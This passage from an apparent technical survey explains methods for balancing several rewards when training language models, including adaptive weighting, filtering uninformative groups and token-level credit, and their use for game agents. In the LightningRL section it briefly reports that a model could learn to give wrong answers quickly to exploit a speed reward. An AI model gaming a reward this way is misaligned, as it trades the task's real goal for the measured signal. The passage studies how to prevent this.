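Several methods keep GDPO's separate standardisation and adjust the weights during training. Zheng and colleagues base their weights on how often each reward varies within a group. They show that under idealised GDPO, a reward's advantage energy (its summed squared advantages) is proportional to the share of groups in which that reward varies. In the earlier example with 16 responses per prompt and a 1% chance of a correct answer, correctness varies in about 15% of groups, while format varies in nearly all. Correctness therefore has about 15% as much advantage energy as format, even after standardisation.

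Their method, Density-Aware Reward Aggregation (DARA), multiplies each reward's advantages by a factor proportional to

1 / √(share of groups in which the reward varies)

Correctness would get about 2.6 times the weight of format, which makes their energies equal. DARA recalculates the factors for every batch. It can't add information about correctness in the 85% of groups where every answer is wrong, so it gives more weight to the remaining groups, including any mistakes by the program that checks the answers.

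In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) discarded uninformative groups. They trained language models that can write several tokens at once, using one reward for correct answers and another for speed. Standardising the rewards separately made training steadier and faster, but when every response in a group was wrong, only the speed reward varied, so the model could learn to give wrong answers quickly. They therefore kept a prompt only if at least one response was correct and the responses differed enough in speed. Without this filter, training eventually collapsed. They also trained the model to imitate its own correct responses, which kept accuracy from drifting down. Filtering requires much more sampling when successes are rare. At a 1% success rate with 16 responses per prompt, a developer would have to sample nearly seven prompts on average to find one with a correct answer.

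Wang and colleagues instead reduce the weight of a reward as it approaches its maximum. Let sₖ be the average of reward k over the batch, as a fraction of the distance from its lowest to its highest possible value. The adjusted weight is

w̃ₖ = wₖ(1 − sₖ)^γ

where γ controls the strength of the adjustment (it is not the discount factor here). With γ = 0.75, a length reward at 95% of its maximum keeps about 11% of its weight, and a correctness reward at 50% keeps about 59%. Correctness then has between five and six times as much weight as length.

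In the test with the strict length reward, this method raised average accuracy to 49.9%, slightly above the untrained model and well above GDPO's 42.6%. Its responses averaged 856 tokens, compared with 487 for GDPO, so part of the gain came from easing the pressure on length. An existing method that bases the weights on how much each reward varies reached 47.4% with an average of 855 tokens. The 2.5-point gap between the two adaptive methods is only slightly larger than the standard deviations between runs, about 2 points. Adjusting the weights appears to help, but the evidence doesn't establish which rule is best.

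Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of an unreliable reward by setting the length reward to zero for a fixed proportion of responses, regardless of their length. Without this corruption, training improved correctness by about 10 to 12 percentage points. Corrupting 10% of length rewards changed correctness by less than half a point under every method. Corrupting 30% reduced the improvement by 5.9 points under GDPO, by 2.1 to 2.7 points under their own method, and by 10.2 points, nearly all of the improvement, under DVAO, which sets weights using the rewards' variance. These were single runs, but they show that errors in one reward can slow learning from another.

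### Giving each reward to the tokens it concerns

Under GRPO and GDPO, a mistake in one word lowers the advantage of every token in the response. Zhai and colleagues keep GDPO's advantages but divide each one unevenly among the tokens. To find the tokens that matter to a reward, they feed the finished response back to the model twice, with and without the information the checking program used for that reward (such as a reference answer or an error message) in the prompt. They treat a token as relevant to the reward if the information greatly changes the model's prediction at that token.

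Let qₖ,ₜ be the size of this change at token t and q̄ₖ its average over the response. The token receives the reward's advantage multiplied by

(1 − β) + βqₖ,ₜ / q̄ₖ

With β = 0.5, the value used in the main tests, a token with five times the average relevance has a weight of 3, and an irrelevant one has 0.5. The weights average 1, so the reward's overall weight in the response stays the same.

For database queries, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71.6% under GDPO to 73.2%. When the researchers shuffled the weights among the tokens, accuracy fell to 71.0%, so the gain depended on giving credit to the right tokens. On instruction-following tasks, average scores rose by 0.7 to 1.2 points. The effect on learning speed was larger. After 10 steps of tool-calling training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used the right format 97% of the time, compared with 2% under GDPO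 and 4% under GRPO, though the final accuracies were close. Each training step took 10% to 20% longer.

The method works only if someone can write down the information behind a reward and adding it changes the model's predictions. Zhai and colleagues note that the method can't assign a length reward to particular tokens, because length is a property of the whole response. A judgement such as "this episode felt unfair" may have the same problem.

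### What carries over to game agents

Most of these experiments used rule-based rewards, each giving one number for a short response. A game developer can imitate GRPO's groups by starting several episodes from the same saved game state and comparing their totals. Standardising the total points and the preference separately would then give both equal influence, as in the 1,000-step example. But every action in an episode would get the same advantage, including hundreds that had nothing to do with the style people liked. Chance events can also give identical play different scores, whereas a rule-based checker always gives the same response the same reward.

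The length reward in the mathematics experiments lost its influence once nearly all responses complied, because a response can't earn more than 1 for being short enough. Game points usually have no such limit, so an agent that keeps finding ways to score more will keep producing differences in points, and a developer can't count on the preference regaining its influence later in training. Wang and colleagues' weighting rule also requires a lowest and highest possible value for each reward. A Bradley–Terry preference score has neither, and many game scores have no maximum. The developer could use a target score as the maximum, but that target would then partly determine how much style matters.

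The conditional reward is easier to transfer to game agents. If an agent learns to score points long before it learns the preferred style, the developer can reward the points only in episodes that meet a style standard, with the precautions described for gates. NVIDIA's length experiment suggests that this can work where moderate changes to a weight do not, but the condition there was a correct answer, which a program could check against a known solution. A learned preference model makes more mistakes than such a check. These studies come closest to testing such errors with the corrupted length rewards.
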